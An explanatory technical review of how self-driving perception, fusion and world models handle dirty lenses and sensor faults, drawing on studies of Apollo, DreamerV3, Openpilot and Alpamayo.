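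A tracker that treats detector errors as independent can also drop a real object. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from a public driving dataset. A lidar-based detector missed a vehicle for three frames after detecting it for some time, probably because the vehicle was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Suppose the tracker had put the probability that the vehicle existed at 99.9%, and the detector misses a vehicle 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the tracker lowers the probability that the vehicle exists to 11%.

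Motro and Ghosh corrected this by giving each object a hidden property indicating whether the detector can currently detect it. This property tends to stay the same from one frame to the next, so one miss makes another more likely. With this change, the vehicle's probability stays at 87.5% after the three misses. A patch of mud in front of a pedestrian would cause a similar run of misses.

They also modelled false detections that persist, and the changes improved tracking with all three detectors they tested. But they assumed that most false detections come from stationary roadside objects that look like a vehicle from a certain angle. A smudge moves with the camera, so the false detections it causes need a different model.

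### Telling a smudge from an object

One solution is to include the smudge as a possible explanation. Suppose the initial probability is 1% for a smudge in that part of the lens and 0.1% for a vehicle, and that either would produce the same vehicle-like patch. Each frame multiplies the weight of both explanations by 1.5, so the smudge stays ten times as likely as the vehicle. After 30 frames, the probabilities are about 91% for the smudge and 9% for the vehicle. More frames can't raise the vehicle's probability above 1 in 11 unless the evidence changes.

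Movement, the clue that Uřičář and colleagues suggested for detecting mud, provides that kind of evidence. As a car drives forward, a parked vehicle grows and shifts in the image, but a smudge doesn't. If each frame favours the smudge by 3 to 1, five frames turn odds of 10 to 1 into 2,430 to 1, and the probability of a vehicle drops to about 0.04%.

A vehicle ahead that travels at the car's speed is harder to tell from a smudge, because both stay in roughly the same place in the image. A tracker that converts the smudge's position into road coordinates would get an object that always keeps pace with the car, as traffic often does. Turning and braking can reveal the difference, since a real vehicle wouldn't copy every movement of the car at the same instant.

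### Learned world models with damaged images

Learned world models often combine prediction and observation in a similar way, and *Physical AI* (2026) sets out the general method. The model predicts the next state of the scene from its previous estimate and the machine's action, then corrects the prediction according to how well each possible state explains the new observation. The method assumes that, given the true state and known sensor conditions, each observation is independent of earlier ones. This assumption can still hold when the lens is smudged if the model includes the smudge as a sensor condition, but an unknown smudge violates it.

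Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used the gap between prediction and observation to detect bad sensor data. Most of their experiments used DreamerV3, a learned world model that keeps a compressed memory of what has happened. It predicts the current state from this memory alone, then makes a second estimate using the new sensor data as well. The researchers measure "surprise" as the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

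surprise = sum over possible states of q × ln(q ÷ p)

Here p is a state's predicted probability and q is its probability after the new data. Suppose the model predicts a 90% chance that a lane is clear and a 10% chance that it is blocked. If the new image leaves these numbers unchanged, the surprise is 0. If it changes them to 50% each, the surprise is about 0.51. (DreamerV3's real internal states are abstract codes without such convenient names.)

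In simulated driving, the researchers corrupted the sensor inputs with glare, noise, blocked areas and delays, always leaving at least one sensor unaffected. They had trained the model to work with some sensors missing, and their program searched for the combination of sensors that produced the least surprise and ignored the rest. As more sensors failed, the ordinary model's driving score often fell to around zero or below, while the modified version's score usually declined only slightly.

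When it had only one sensor, the program rejected any image that the model reconstructed unusually badly and used the model's prediction instead. This version scored best in a four-lane driving test. Damaging a larger share of the frames generally hurt performance more than making the damage stronger. That makes dirt a concern, because it can stay on the lens for the whole drive.

Using surprise to test sensors has a serious weakness, because a pedestrian stepping into the road is also surprising, and a sensor that misses her may match the prediction best. Once a persistent smudge enters the model's memory, the model may also begin to predict it, and the surprise would fall. The test for a single sensor doesn't use the memory, so it could keep rejecting the smudged images, but the car would then rely on predictions that drift further from the real scene over time. Zollicoffer and colleagues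 suggest that a car in this situation could pull over.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a model lower its confidence when observations conflict. If the conflict remains, the model should hold an "ambiguous belief" while the machine looks again, plans more cautiously or switches to a safe fallback. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's system replaced each label with the next, and the conflict between labels didn't make the car slow down.

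*Beyond Task Success* (Lee and Zhang, 2026) simulated water drops that are closer to real contamination because they stayed in the same place for a whole episode. Eight drops covered 20% of the image while a world model called DINO-WM planned the movements of a simulated robot working with a drawer. Less than 10% of the difference the drops made to the model's internal state remained when the model predicted the future, but this was still enough to change the top choice among 300 candidate plans in 27 of 50 tasks.

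Old information had a more lasting effect. When the researchers replaced the latest frame with the previous one, 57% of the initial difference remained. The plan that had ranked first with clean images fell to a median rank of 19th. The effect on the robot's success is less clear. The robot completed 60% of the tasks with clean images, 52% in low light and 66% when all the images arrived late. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain each of these differences, so the experiment can't show which type of damage is the most dangerous.

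The choice of image encoder also makes a large difference. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) paired several video encoders with the same type of predictor and planner. With damaged or partly hidden images, a simulated robot completed 83 of 180 episodes using V-JEPA 2.1, 12 using VideoPrism and 1 using VideoMAEv2. VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 had already failed most episodes with clean images, so the gap isn't purely due to robustness.

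In a separate test of action recognition, they removed large parts of each video. VideoPrism's internal features barely changed, with a similarity of more than 0.98 out of 1 to those from the clean videos, yet it identified only 2.7% of the actions correctly, compared with 46.1% for V-JEPA 2.1. A monitor that looked only for large changes in VideoPrism's features would have missed the failure.

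## Baidu Apollo with faulty cameras and lidars

A car with several sensors can build a correct world model even when one of them is dirty, if its fusion software relies on the others. Researchers have tested this on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, whose robotaxi service had driven more than 390 million kilometres by October 2026, according to *Apollo World* (2026). *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes version 7 of Apollo, in which separate programs for the cameras, lidar and radar each detect, classify and track obstacles, and a fusion program merges their results into one list for prediction and planning.

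*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes FADE, a fault-injection method that puts simulated faults into Apollo's camera and lidar data and records how a simulated car then drives.

### How FADE finds harmful faults

FADE has 16 models of camera faults and 8 of lidar faults. Seven of the camera faults, such as a cracked lens, start inside the camera or damage it. The other nine come from outside and include mud, dust, rain, snow, mist and ice on the lens.

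The rain model draws slanted streaks with random positions, lengths and angles, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Inside a streak, it imitates the distortion from water by mixing each original pixel with random noise, in proportions set by a randomly chosen transparency. This is the blending formula for a dot on a lens, with noise in place of the dirt's colour, so it also ignores how real drops bend light.

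For each fault, Tian and colleagues generated 100 traffic scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections. All other road users had to start within range of the car's sensors and share a stretch of road with it, so that the car had something to react to. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with different scenario values.

They counted four kinds of safety violation:

- hitting something
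- blocking or interrupting another road user
- speeding or running a red light
- failing to reach the destination that the car reached without the fault

A violation counts only if the car drives the same scenario without any violation when its sensors are working. Otherwise, a mistake that Apollo would have made anyway might be attributed to the fault. Ceccarelli and Secci's driving program, for example, had a few collisions even with clean images.

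Under the last item on the list, FADE would record a violation even if a car detected its dirty lens and pulled over safely, because the car would not reach its destination. The totals therefore mix crashes with what might be sensible caution. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of the violations to future work.

FADE also uses a genetic algorithm to search for harmful settings of each fault, such as the length and transparency of the rain streaks. It starts with random settings and runs the scenario with each. It then favours the settings that bring the car closest to a collision, compared with the fault-free run, or push it furthest from its fault-free path. It combines pairs of these settings, changes some values at random and runs the scenario again. It stops when the best four settings stay the same for three rounds.

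A fault counts as dangerous in a scenario if more than five of the settings tried cause a violation. The published averages appear to be the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which this happened, since no total exceeds 100. A score of 25 for mud means that the search found several harmful patterns of mud in about a quarter of the scenarios, not that a muddy lens makes Apollo fail a quarter of the time. When the researchers replaced the search with random settings, they found fewer violations.

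The clean car gets only one run per scenario while the faulty car gets many, so chance failures could inflate the scores. This probably happened rarely, because the mildest faults went through the same search and scored close to zero.

### Mud, dust and ice on Apollo's camera

The camera faults had very different effects:

| Camera fault | What it imitates | Average violations |
|---|---|---|
| Mist | Fogged lens | 0.2 |
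| Internal dirt | Dirt inside the camera | 0.4 |
| Brightness change | Worn lens parts | 0.5 |
| Deflection | Camera turned by a bumpy road | 0.6 |
| Displacement | Camera moved by a bumpy road | 0.6 |
| Dust | Dust on the lens | 1.8 |
| Ice | Ice on the lens | 2.7 |
| White balance shift | Red or orange tint at sunset | 9.4 |
| Rain | Drops and streaks on the lens | 10.2 |
| Snow | Snow grains on the lens | 22.6 |
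| External scatter | Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 |
| Blur | Faulty circuits | 25.0 |
| Lens occlusion | Plastic bag or paper over the lens | 25.8 |
| Overexposure | High beams or reflections | 28.1 |
| Internal scatter | Colour noise from a faulty image processor | 33.3 |
| Broken lens | Lens hit by a stone | 34.2 |

Tian and colleagues attribute the differences to what remains of the image. Mist and dust form a thin layer that softens the picture and lowers its contrast but preserves the outlines of objects, so lidar can make up for what the camera loses. A cracked lens, heavy blur or mud spots destroy edges and textures, so Apollo may miss or misclassify an object. The resulting violations happened when nearby road users changed how they were moving, which is when up-to-date information matters most.

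This explanation fits most of the table, but not the paper's discussion of ice. In one passage, the researchers group ice with heavy snow as a severe obstruction that blocks much of the light. But ice scored 2.7 in their results and snow 22.6, and another passage lists ice among the faults that rarely cause violations. The measured result is the better guide to what happened in the simulator, though it may be low only because the simulated ice was thin, since heavy ice was very damaging in Ceccarelli and Secci's tests.

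The scores depend heavily on how the software simulates each fault. Tian and colleagues also tested Apollo with image damage from an earlier benchmark, using the same scenarios and the same search. The benchmark's brightness increase caused 9.6 violations, while FADE's overexposure, the closest match, caused 28.1. Image noise caused 18.6 violations in the benchmark's version and 33.3 in FADE's. The researchers argue that their search copes with any range of settings, but it can't cover dust thicker than the model allows, so the low score for dust applies only to the thicknesses simulated.

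### A yellow light that Apollo read as green

The explanation about outlines doesn't account for the white balance fault, which only tints the image and leaves every edge in place. This fault caused more than five times as many violations as dust did, and all of its violations involved traffic lights. When the image had a light red tint, Apollo read a green light as red and stopped at the intersection, holding up traffic. When the tint was light yellow, Apollo read a yellow light as green and drove through, even when it had not yet reached the stop line.

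Lidar couldn't correct these mistakes because it measures shape and distance, not the colour of a lamp. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) confirms that Apollo gets the state of traffic lights from camera images and passes it to the planner. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* warns that a driving system's sensors can overlap enough to identify faults in obstacle detection but not in traffic-light recognition.

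### Why lidar faults did more damage

Lidar faults caused far more violations than camera faults:

| Lidar fault | Average violations |
|---|---|
| Line fault (noise from faulty circuits) | 51.0 |
| Beam loss (ageing lasers) | 60.8 |
| Strong light | 65.7 |
| Crosstalk (signals from other cars' lidars) | 78.6 |
| Rain, snow, mist or mud on the surface | 85.8 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
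| Displacement | 90.6 |
| Deflection | 95.0 |

The difference between camera and lidar faults is greatest when the sensor is misaligned. Turning the camera caused 0.6 violations, while tilting the lidar caused 95. Tian and colleagues attribute this to Apollo using lidar to locate and avoid obstacles, and the camera mainly to help classify them. A tilted lidar still returns a dense and apparently normal set of points, but in the wrong places. At 50 metres, a 2-degree tilt moves a point up or down by about 1.7 metres, more than the height of many cars.

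Fusion can remove one sensor's error and keep another's when it weights the sensors unequally. One common method weights each distance estimate by 1 divided by its variance, the square of its typical error. If the camera is typically wrong by 2 metres and the lidar by 0.2 metres, the weights are 1/4 and 1/0.04, or 0.25 and 25, so the lidar gets 99% of the weight. A 5-metre camera error caused by mud then moves the combined estimate by only 5 centimetres, while a 5-metre lidar error moves it by 4.95 metres. Apollo's fusion is more elaborate, but any method that gives one sensor a fixed, dominant weight will pass on most of that sensor's error.

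Adjusting each sensor's weight to its condition would help. Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo may do this as a lidar ages, gradually relying more on other sensors. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it injected faults into separate short drives and didn't simulate years of wear. Beam loss also scored only about five points below strong light, so the evidence is weak that Apollo copes better with ageing than with outside interference.

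The argument for fusion is also incomplete because the researchers didn't run Apollo with the camera alone, so they couldn't measure how many violations the lidar prevented. Dust may have scored low because lidar filled in the missing information, or because the simulated dust would have done little harm even without lidar.

Other studies support the first explanation. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that a clean lidar largely made up for blocked cameras in a widely used fusion network. *MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that kept 85.2% of its average precision without camera data, but only 67.3% without lidar. Its developers randomly removed sensors during training so that it would learn to work without them.

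However, lidar isn't always the trusted sensor, and some cars don't have one. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) examined Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that combines a camera with radar and gives priority to the camera. In one simulated drive, a car ahead collided with another while changing lanes and blocked the road. The radar measured its position accurately. The camera was less accurate, and its program's confidence in the detection was 49.9%. Openpilot ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence was below 50%, so it kept driving and hit the car. The confidence score was arguably reasonable, and the fault lay in the rule, which treated an uncertain detection as if the road were empty.

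*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a corrupted sensor with a good one can give worse results than using the good one alone. In tests that involved labeling every part of a three-dimensional scene and separating the individual objects, sensor failures and misalignment lowered the scores of leading fusion methods by 5 to 16 percentage points. A network that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, while a strong competitor lost about 5. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) also reduced the drop in performance from missing or corrupted data by changing the fusion stage.

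### When both sensors have the same problem

To give less weight to a bad sensor, the software must identify which sensor is bad. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* proposes comparing every pair of outputs in Apollo. If the camera and lidar report different numbers of obstacles in an area that both can see, at least one of them has missed an obstacle or reported one that isn't there. Other checks detect positions that differ by at least 2.5 metres and conflicting classes.

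When two sensors disagree, comparing them can't show which one is wrong, but adding a third sensor can. The paper proves a more general version. One of its conditions for identifying every fault with certainty is that at most (N − 1)/2 faults are active, where N is the number of possible faults. If each sensor has one possible fault, the limit for two sensors is one half, so even a single fault may be impossible to trace to a sensor. With three sensors, the limit rises to one fault.

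That reasoning fails when a single cause affects most of the sensors. Tian and colleagues therefore also injected pairs of faults with a shared cause, such as glare on the camera and the lidar at once. Strong light overexposes the camera image and saturates the lidar's detectors, so neither sensor can compensate for the other. They found that this combination made violations significantly more frequent. Comparing the two sensors might also fail to reveal the fault, because their outputs would agree if both missed the same pedestrian.

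Rain on both sensors caused an average of 38.7 violations, almost four times as many as rain on the camera alone. Oddly, this is less than half the average for a contaminated lidar with a clean camera. The lidar fault also includes snow and mud, so the simulated contamination may have been heavier. Either way, the two averages don't measure how many violations a wet camera adds to those caused by a wet lidar.

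Possenti and colleagues, whose 2026 fault software builds on this line of work, point out that FADE's faults cover only cameras and lidar. Their software adds 26 radar faults, so it could be used to test the effect of a mud splash that hits all three types of sensor.

### Paper and confetti on a real car

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the simulated violations with a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, stuck coloured confetti on it to imitate mud, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. For safety, they used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each fault, they picked ten violations and tried to reproduce them, then repeated this four more times with new selections.

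| Fault on the real car | Average share reproduced | Range over five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Paper over the lens | 60% | 50–70% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% | 50–70% |
| Tilted lidar | 82% | 70–90% |
| Displaced lidar | 80% | 70–90% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% | 80–100% |

The researchers say that more than 60% of the violations could be reproduced, which slightly overstates the result of the test with paper. The result is still good for a simulator, given how hard it is to recreate the exact timing of a traffic scene. But the researchers don't report matching drives with clean sensors on the real car, so some failures may have had other causes. For instance, Apollo might have trouble with a cardboard box that stands in for a pedestrian.

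The road tests included only faults that had done a lot of harm in the simulator. Nobody put real dust, mist or ice on the lens to check that Apollo tolerates them, so the evidence that it tolerates some faults comes only from simulation. All the results come from one driving system. The paper doesn't state which version ran in the simulator, and the one on the car is several years old, so neither set of results necessarily describes Baidu's current robotaxis.

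### Real mud on a car without fusion

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), a study from Munich, provides some of the missing evidence about real contamination. The researchers applied 72 kinds of simulated damage to the camera and lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. The car used two driving systems, a neural network that steered from camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar. Because the systems were separate, neither sensor could correct the other.

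The researchers first measured how much each kind of damage changed the programs' outputs on recorded data, then tested most kinds on the road. For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on the recordings and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 is a perfect match. None of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. For example, simulated raindrops caused eight times as much average steering error on the recordings as a filter that removes broad areas of light and dark. On the road, the car finished its route with the heaviest raindrops, but with the strongest filter setting it had a collision after 96% of the route.

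Lidar results were no easier to predict. One type of noise left about 96% of the original detections in place, yet the car failed at every noise strength tested. Parked vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, and the researchers suspect that this kept the planner from settling on a stable path. An average detection score can't distinguish these short gaps from a few objects that are always missing, although the two give the planner very different world models.

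Lambertenghi and colleagues also put real mud and water drops on the windscreen in front of the camera. The steering network had completed all three runs in normal conditions, but it failed all three with mud, after 43% to 60% of the route, and all three with drops, after 35% to 61%. Sun glare caused collisions in all three runs, two of them within the first 14% of the route. The network had coped with the heaviest simulated drops but not with real ones. The tests with real drops used a longer route, so the comparison isn't exact, but it is a reason not to trust a low score for simulated rain.

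The researchers then retrained the network on its original images plus a damaged copy of each. The retrained network completed every run with mud, drops, glare and a wet road, although the simulated damage was often crude. Each condition had only three runs, all on the street where the network had trained, so the results don't show that the car could handle mud elsewhere. They do suggest that better training can provide some of the protection against camera dirt that a second sensor provides.

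## False perceptions fed to a simulated car

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) gives the example of an insect on a car's rear camera. The software that combined the car's camera images into a surround view drew a giant fly that seemed to block the area around the car. Such software generally treats everything in an image as part of the surroundings, so an insect a few millimetres from the lens can appear metres long. A planner using this view might avoid an object that doesn't exist, or miss a real one hidden behind the fly.

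Tian and colleagues put faults into camera and lidar data, which caused errors in the output of Apollo's perception software. Nascimento and colleagues instead changed the list of objects directly, just before it reached the controller, the program that controls how the car moves. They call these false perceptions hallucinations, a term from psychology, because the controller reacts to them as it would to real objects.

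### One crossing and six kinds of error

In the simulation, a self-driving test car starts 250 metres from a crossing without traffic lights. Five cars with the right of way approach from the left on a one-way street at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicts when gaps will open in the traffic and picks one that is long enough. A run ends when the test car gets across, causes a collision, or stops for good because it finds no safe gap.

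The researchers injected one kind of error at a time:

| Error | What the controller receives | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | A list with one crossing car left out | First, second or third car |
| Blind region | No cars within a wedge on the left | 40, 50 or 60 degrees wide |
| Phantom object | A car that doesn't exist | First, second or third car |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated, as if the camera had turned | 5, 10, 20 or 25 degrees, left or right |
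| Linear drift | All distances to the crossing multiplied by one random number between 0 and 2 | One setting |
| Delay | Out-of-date positions | About 0.29 or 0.58 seconds |

Each error had a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. For an "intermittent" error, the program made a new random draw in every control cycle, about 69 times per second. For a "permanent" error, it made one draw at the start, and the error then either lasted for the whole run or never appeared. Dried mud on a lens most resembles a permanent blind region.

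The 20 settings, five probabilities and two kinds of persistence gave 200 combinations, each run about 50 times. The researchers compared these 9,661 runs with 8,695 in which they injected nothing.

### How much the risk of a collision rose

Nascimento and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. Their published statistics imply that about 1.3% of runs without injected errors ended in a collision, or odds of 0.013, compared with about 3.9% of runs with injected errors, or odds of about 0.04. Dividing the second odds by the first, using unrounded values, gives an odds ratio of 3.09.

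For rare events, an odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages, so collisions became about three times as common. They were still rare, because the baseline was so low. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published odds:

| Error | Odds ratio | Runs with a collision | Drop in mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% | – |
| Missed detection | 5.20 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
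| Blind region | 4.92 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | 2.23 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| Delay | 1.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

Only linear drift had no statistically significant effect on collisions, but it may still be harmful. It was tested at a single setting, so it had only about 480 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its odds ratio is 0.68 to 2.74. Linear drift could therefore moderately reduce the odds of a collision or nearly triple them.

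The odds of a collision also depended on how often the error occurred. They didn't differ significantly from the baseline when the error had a 1% or 5% probability, but they were 2.36 times as high at 10% and 8.53 times as high at 50%. This rise is good evidence that the injected errors caused the extra collisions.

The averages understate the danger of an error that is present. The five probabilities average about 18%, so more than four fifths of the runs labelled "permanent" contained no injected error. Permanent errors still multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86, raising the collision rate to about 4.8%. If the runs without an error had collisions at the baseline rate, about 20% of the runs with one must have ended in a collision. That figure is more relevant than the odds ratio for a car that already has mud on its lens.

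### Why the distance result is doubtful

The mean closest distance between the test car and another car fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres when the researchers injected errors. They interpret this as a reduced safety margin, even in runs without a collision.

But the injected errors can't explain the whole drop. In the runs with permanent errors, the average distance fell by 1.73 metres, although fewer than a fifth of those runs contained an error. To cause that drop alone, each error would have had to reduce the distance by about 9.5 metres, more than the 8.62 metres available. The drop was also almost as large at a probability of 1% (1.62 metres) as at 50% (1.77 metres).

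Something else probably differed between the runs with and without injection. Nascimento and colleagues acknowledge that the distance didn't shrink steadily as errors became more likely, and recommend that future studies count how often each error actually occurs. The collision results are more trustworthy because the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline when errors were rare.

### Why the same error can be harmful or harmless

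Errors about the first crossing car raised the odds of a collision 6.09 times, and errors about the second raised them 5.00 times. Errors about the third car *lowered* the odds to 0.24 times the baseline. (These figures combine missed cars and phantoms.)

An invented example shows how this could happen with missed cars. Suppose three cars will reach the crossing in 10, 13 and 20 seconds. The test car can get there in 9 seconds and needs 4 seconds to cross, so the only safe gap is between the second and third cars.

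- If perception misses the first car, the road seems clear until 13 seconds. The test car enters at 9 seconds and is in the way when the first car arrives at 10.
- If perception misses the second car, the test car enters just after the first and is in the way at 13 seconds.
- If perception misses the third car, the test car enters after the second, as it would have done anyway.

This explains why an error about the third car can be harmless, but not why it would make the crossing safer. There were only about 3 collisions, compared with about 12 expected at the baseline rate, so the improvement may be partly chance. Different starting positions or speeds would probably change which car matters.

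The direction of angular drift also mattered. A rightward drift of 10 degrees multiplied the odds by 4.14, and one of 25 degrees multiplied them by 7.23, the largest increase for any setting. None of the leftward drifts had a significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this difference to the road layout and the direction of the traffic.

Geometry suggests a more specific reason. If a camera turns to the right and the software doesn't correct for it, objects appear further to the left than they are. With a rightward drift of 25 degrees, a car 40 metres to the left on a street 20 metres ahead would appear to be about 45 metres to the left, so the test car would seem to have more time than it does. With the same drift to the left, the other car would appear to be only 28 metres to the left, which would tend to make the controller wait.

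A larger error wasn't always worse. A blind region 50 degrees wide multiplied the odds by 6.12 and one of 60 degrees by 5.28, though the uncertainty is too large to rank the two. The direction of each blind region was random, so a narrow one could hide an approaching car while a wide one hid an empty stretch of road. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but one of 0.58 seconds, in which a car at 54 km/h travels almost 9 metres, tripled the odds.

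In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this dependence on place as the basis for a method. They insert an imaginary object at many points around a car and check whether the planner would then choose a different action. Drivers do something similar when they check the blind spot before changing lanes but not when driving straight on. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, an added object cannot make it brake harder, so there is no place where one would change the planner's choice.

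The method was designed to save computing time by examining only the sensitive parts of the image at high resolution. On three collections of driving images, it led to the same action as a full high-resolution analysis about 98% of the time, using about a quarter of the pixels. The study didn't test dirty lenses, but the same check could help determine whether a smear covers something the car needs to detect.

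### Missed objects compared with phantoms

Standard detection scores ignore most of this. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead calculate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. If the other object's speed is constant, the formula is:

required braking = closing speed² ÷ (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

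A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, can brake gently, at about 0.7 m/s², if it detects the vehicle at 50 metres. If it detects the vehicle at 10 metres, it must brake hard, at 4.2 m/s². A detection score would count a miss at either distance as the same mistake. In recorded drives from two public collections, 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error.

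Phantoms are scored differently, by adding up the unnecessary slowing over time. One phantom vehicle stayed about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the lost speed added up to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

The crossing simulation's odds ratio of 2.23 leaves out much of the trouble that phantoms can cause. A run counted as collision-free even if a phantom made the test car wait forever, and the simulation had no following car that could hit it from behind. Nascimento and colleagues suggest that later studies also count failed crossings.

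*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) provides independent evidence that missed objects are especially dangerous. In its highway simulations, they did more damage than any other type of perception error. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, much as Uber's system in Tempe discarded an object's history when its label changed.

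### What the method gains and loses

Nascimento and colleagues skip the sensors, so they can test a controller against perception errors from any cause. The controller receives the same input whether mud, a software fault or an overloaded processor caused the system to miss a car. Engineers can also test errors that nobody has yet traced to a cause, and they don't have to simulate realistic camera images.

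The risk from mud depends on both how likely the mud is to cause a given error and how likely that error is to cause a collision. The crossing study measures only the second. If mud often made the perception system misplace cars but rarely made it miss them, angular drift could matter more than missed detection, despite its lower odds ratio.

Real dirt can also cause several errors at once. The giant fly, for example, adds a phantom object and blocks part of the view, but the study never tested those two errors together. It used a deliberately simple controller and the same crossing in every run. A more cautious controller might check whether a car that vanished from the list was still there, and a different road could change which errors are harmless.

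### Models that learn realistic errors

A perception error model takes the true positions of objects in a simulator and returns what a particular perception system would probably report. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses models built by hand. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) learns them from data by running Apollo's perception software on nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the correct labels.

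The model divides the car's surroundings into zones by distance and direction, and accounts for how much of an object is visible. For each combination, it learns how large the position errors tend to be and how likely an object is to be detected, given whether it was detected a moment earlier. A missed object can therefore stay missing for a realistic length of time.

Piazzoni and colleagues then ran Apollo in a simulator with errors typical of a camera alone, a lidar alone, or a camera, lidar and radar together. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within a metre of the person in 99.2% of 500 runs, while the other two versions never did. This supports the view that lidar protected Apollo from many of the camera faults in Tian and colleagues' tests.

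The camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its estimate of the person's position was so far off that Apollo didn't predict the collision. Position error was the main problem here, whereas missed detections were the most harmful error at the simulated crossing. Which errors do the most harm evidently depends on the situation, the size of the errors and the controller.

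The model can't produce phantoms, because it only alters objects that exist. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a neural network that imitates three camera-based detectors, including their false detections. The researchers also searched for the errors that would most disturb a planner while remaining plausible for the detector. For one detector, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes with typical errors and 6.20% with the worst plausible errors. For another, the harmful errors were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones.

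*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) used a search to find combinations of small, well-timed errors that made a planner fail even though perception scored very well on standard measures.

All these learned models reproduce the errors in their training recordings. Piazzoni and colleagues propose adding conditions such as weather. If engineers trained a model on recordings made through muddy lenses, they could also use it to estimate how often mud causes each kind of error, which the crossing study does not establish.

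## Driving models that explain their decisions, tested with degraded cameras

An end-to-end driving network usually has no object list for an engineer to check. Some newer ones write a sentence explaining each driving decision, which could make their mistakes easier to find. These are vision-language-action models, which take images and text and output a movement, here the car's path over the next few seconds. If damage to the camera image changes the explanation, that change could serve as a warning. But the model could also confidently explain a scene that its cameras barely show, which would hide the problem.

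### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Much of the research uses Alpamayo, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA with about 10 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes its design. The model's inputs are the car's past movement and recent images from several cameras. An encoder turns each image into tokens, the units a language model works with. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, one for each square of 28 by 28 pixels.

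A language model then writes a short explanation, such as that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. NVIDIA calls this a Chain of Causation. A separate part, the action expert, produces the path. It refines random numbers in several steps into 64 pairs of values, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair consists of an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. Standard motion formulas convert these values into a 6.4-second path.

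According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert uses the language model's stored calculations for the images, past movement and explanation. The path it produces therefore doesn't have to match the explanation. If the explanation leaves out a braking car, the action expert may still slow the vehicle because of the image data. It may also fail to act on a correct explanation.

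NVIDIA trained the model on recorded drives labelled with decisions and their visible causes. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to improve the explanations and make the paths agree with them. Agreement improved by 37%. In simulated drives, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only paths.

### Noise, darkness and fog

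In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes. They ran each scene with clean images and then with each of eight corruptions: four strengths of random noise, two of fog, one darkening and one brightening. Each corruption affected all the cameras at once, and none imitated dirt on a lens.

An explanation counted as changed if even one word differed from the clean version. The researchers reset the model's random choices before each run so that random variation couldn't cause a difference. They also measured how far each planned path was from the one the car took in the recording (the mean error) and from the one planned with clean images (the path shift).

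| Corruption | Mean error | Explanations changed | Path shift over 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Slight noise | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Brightening | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Moderate noise | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Darkening | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
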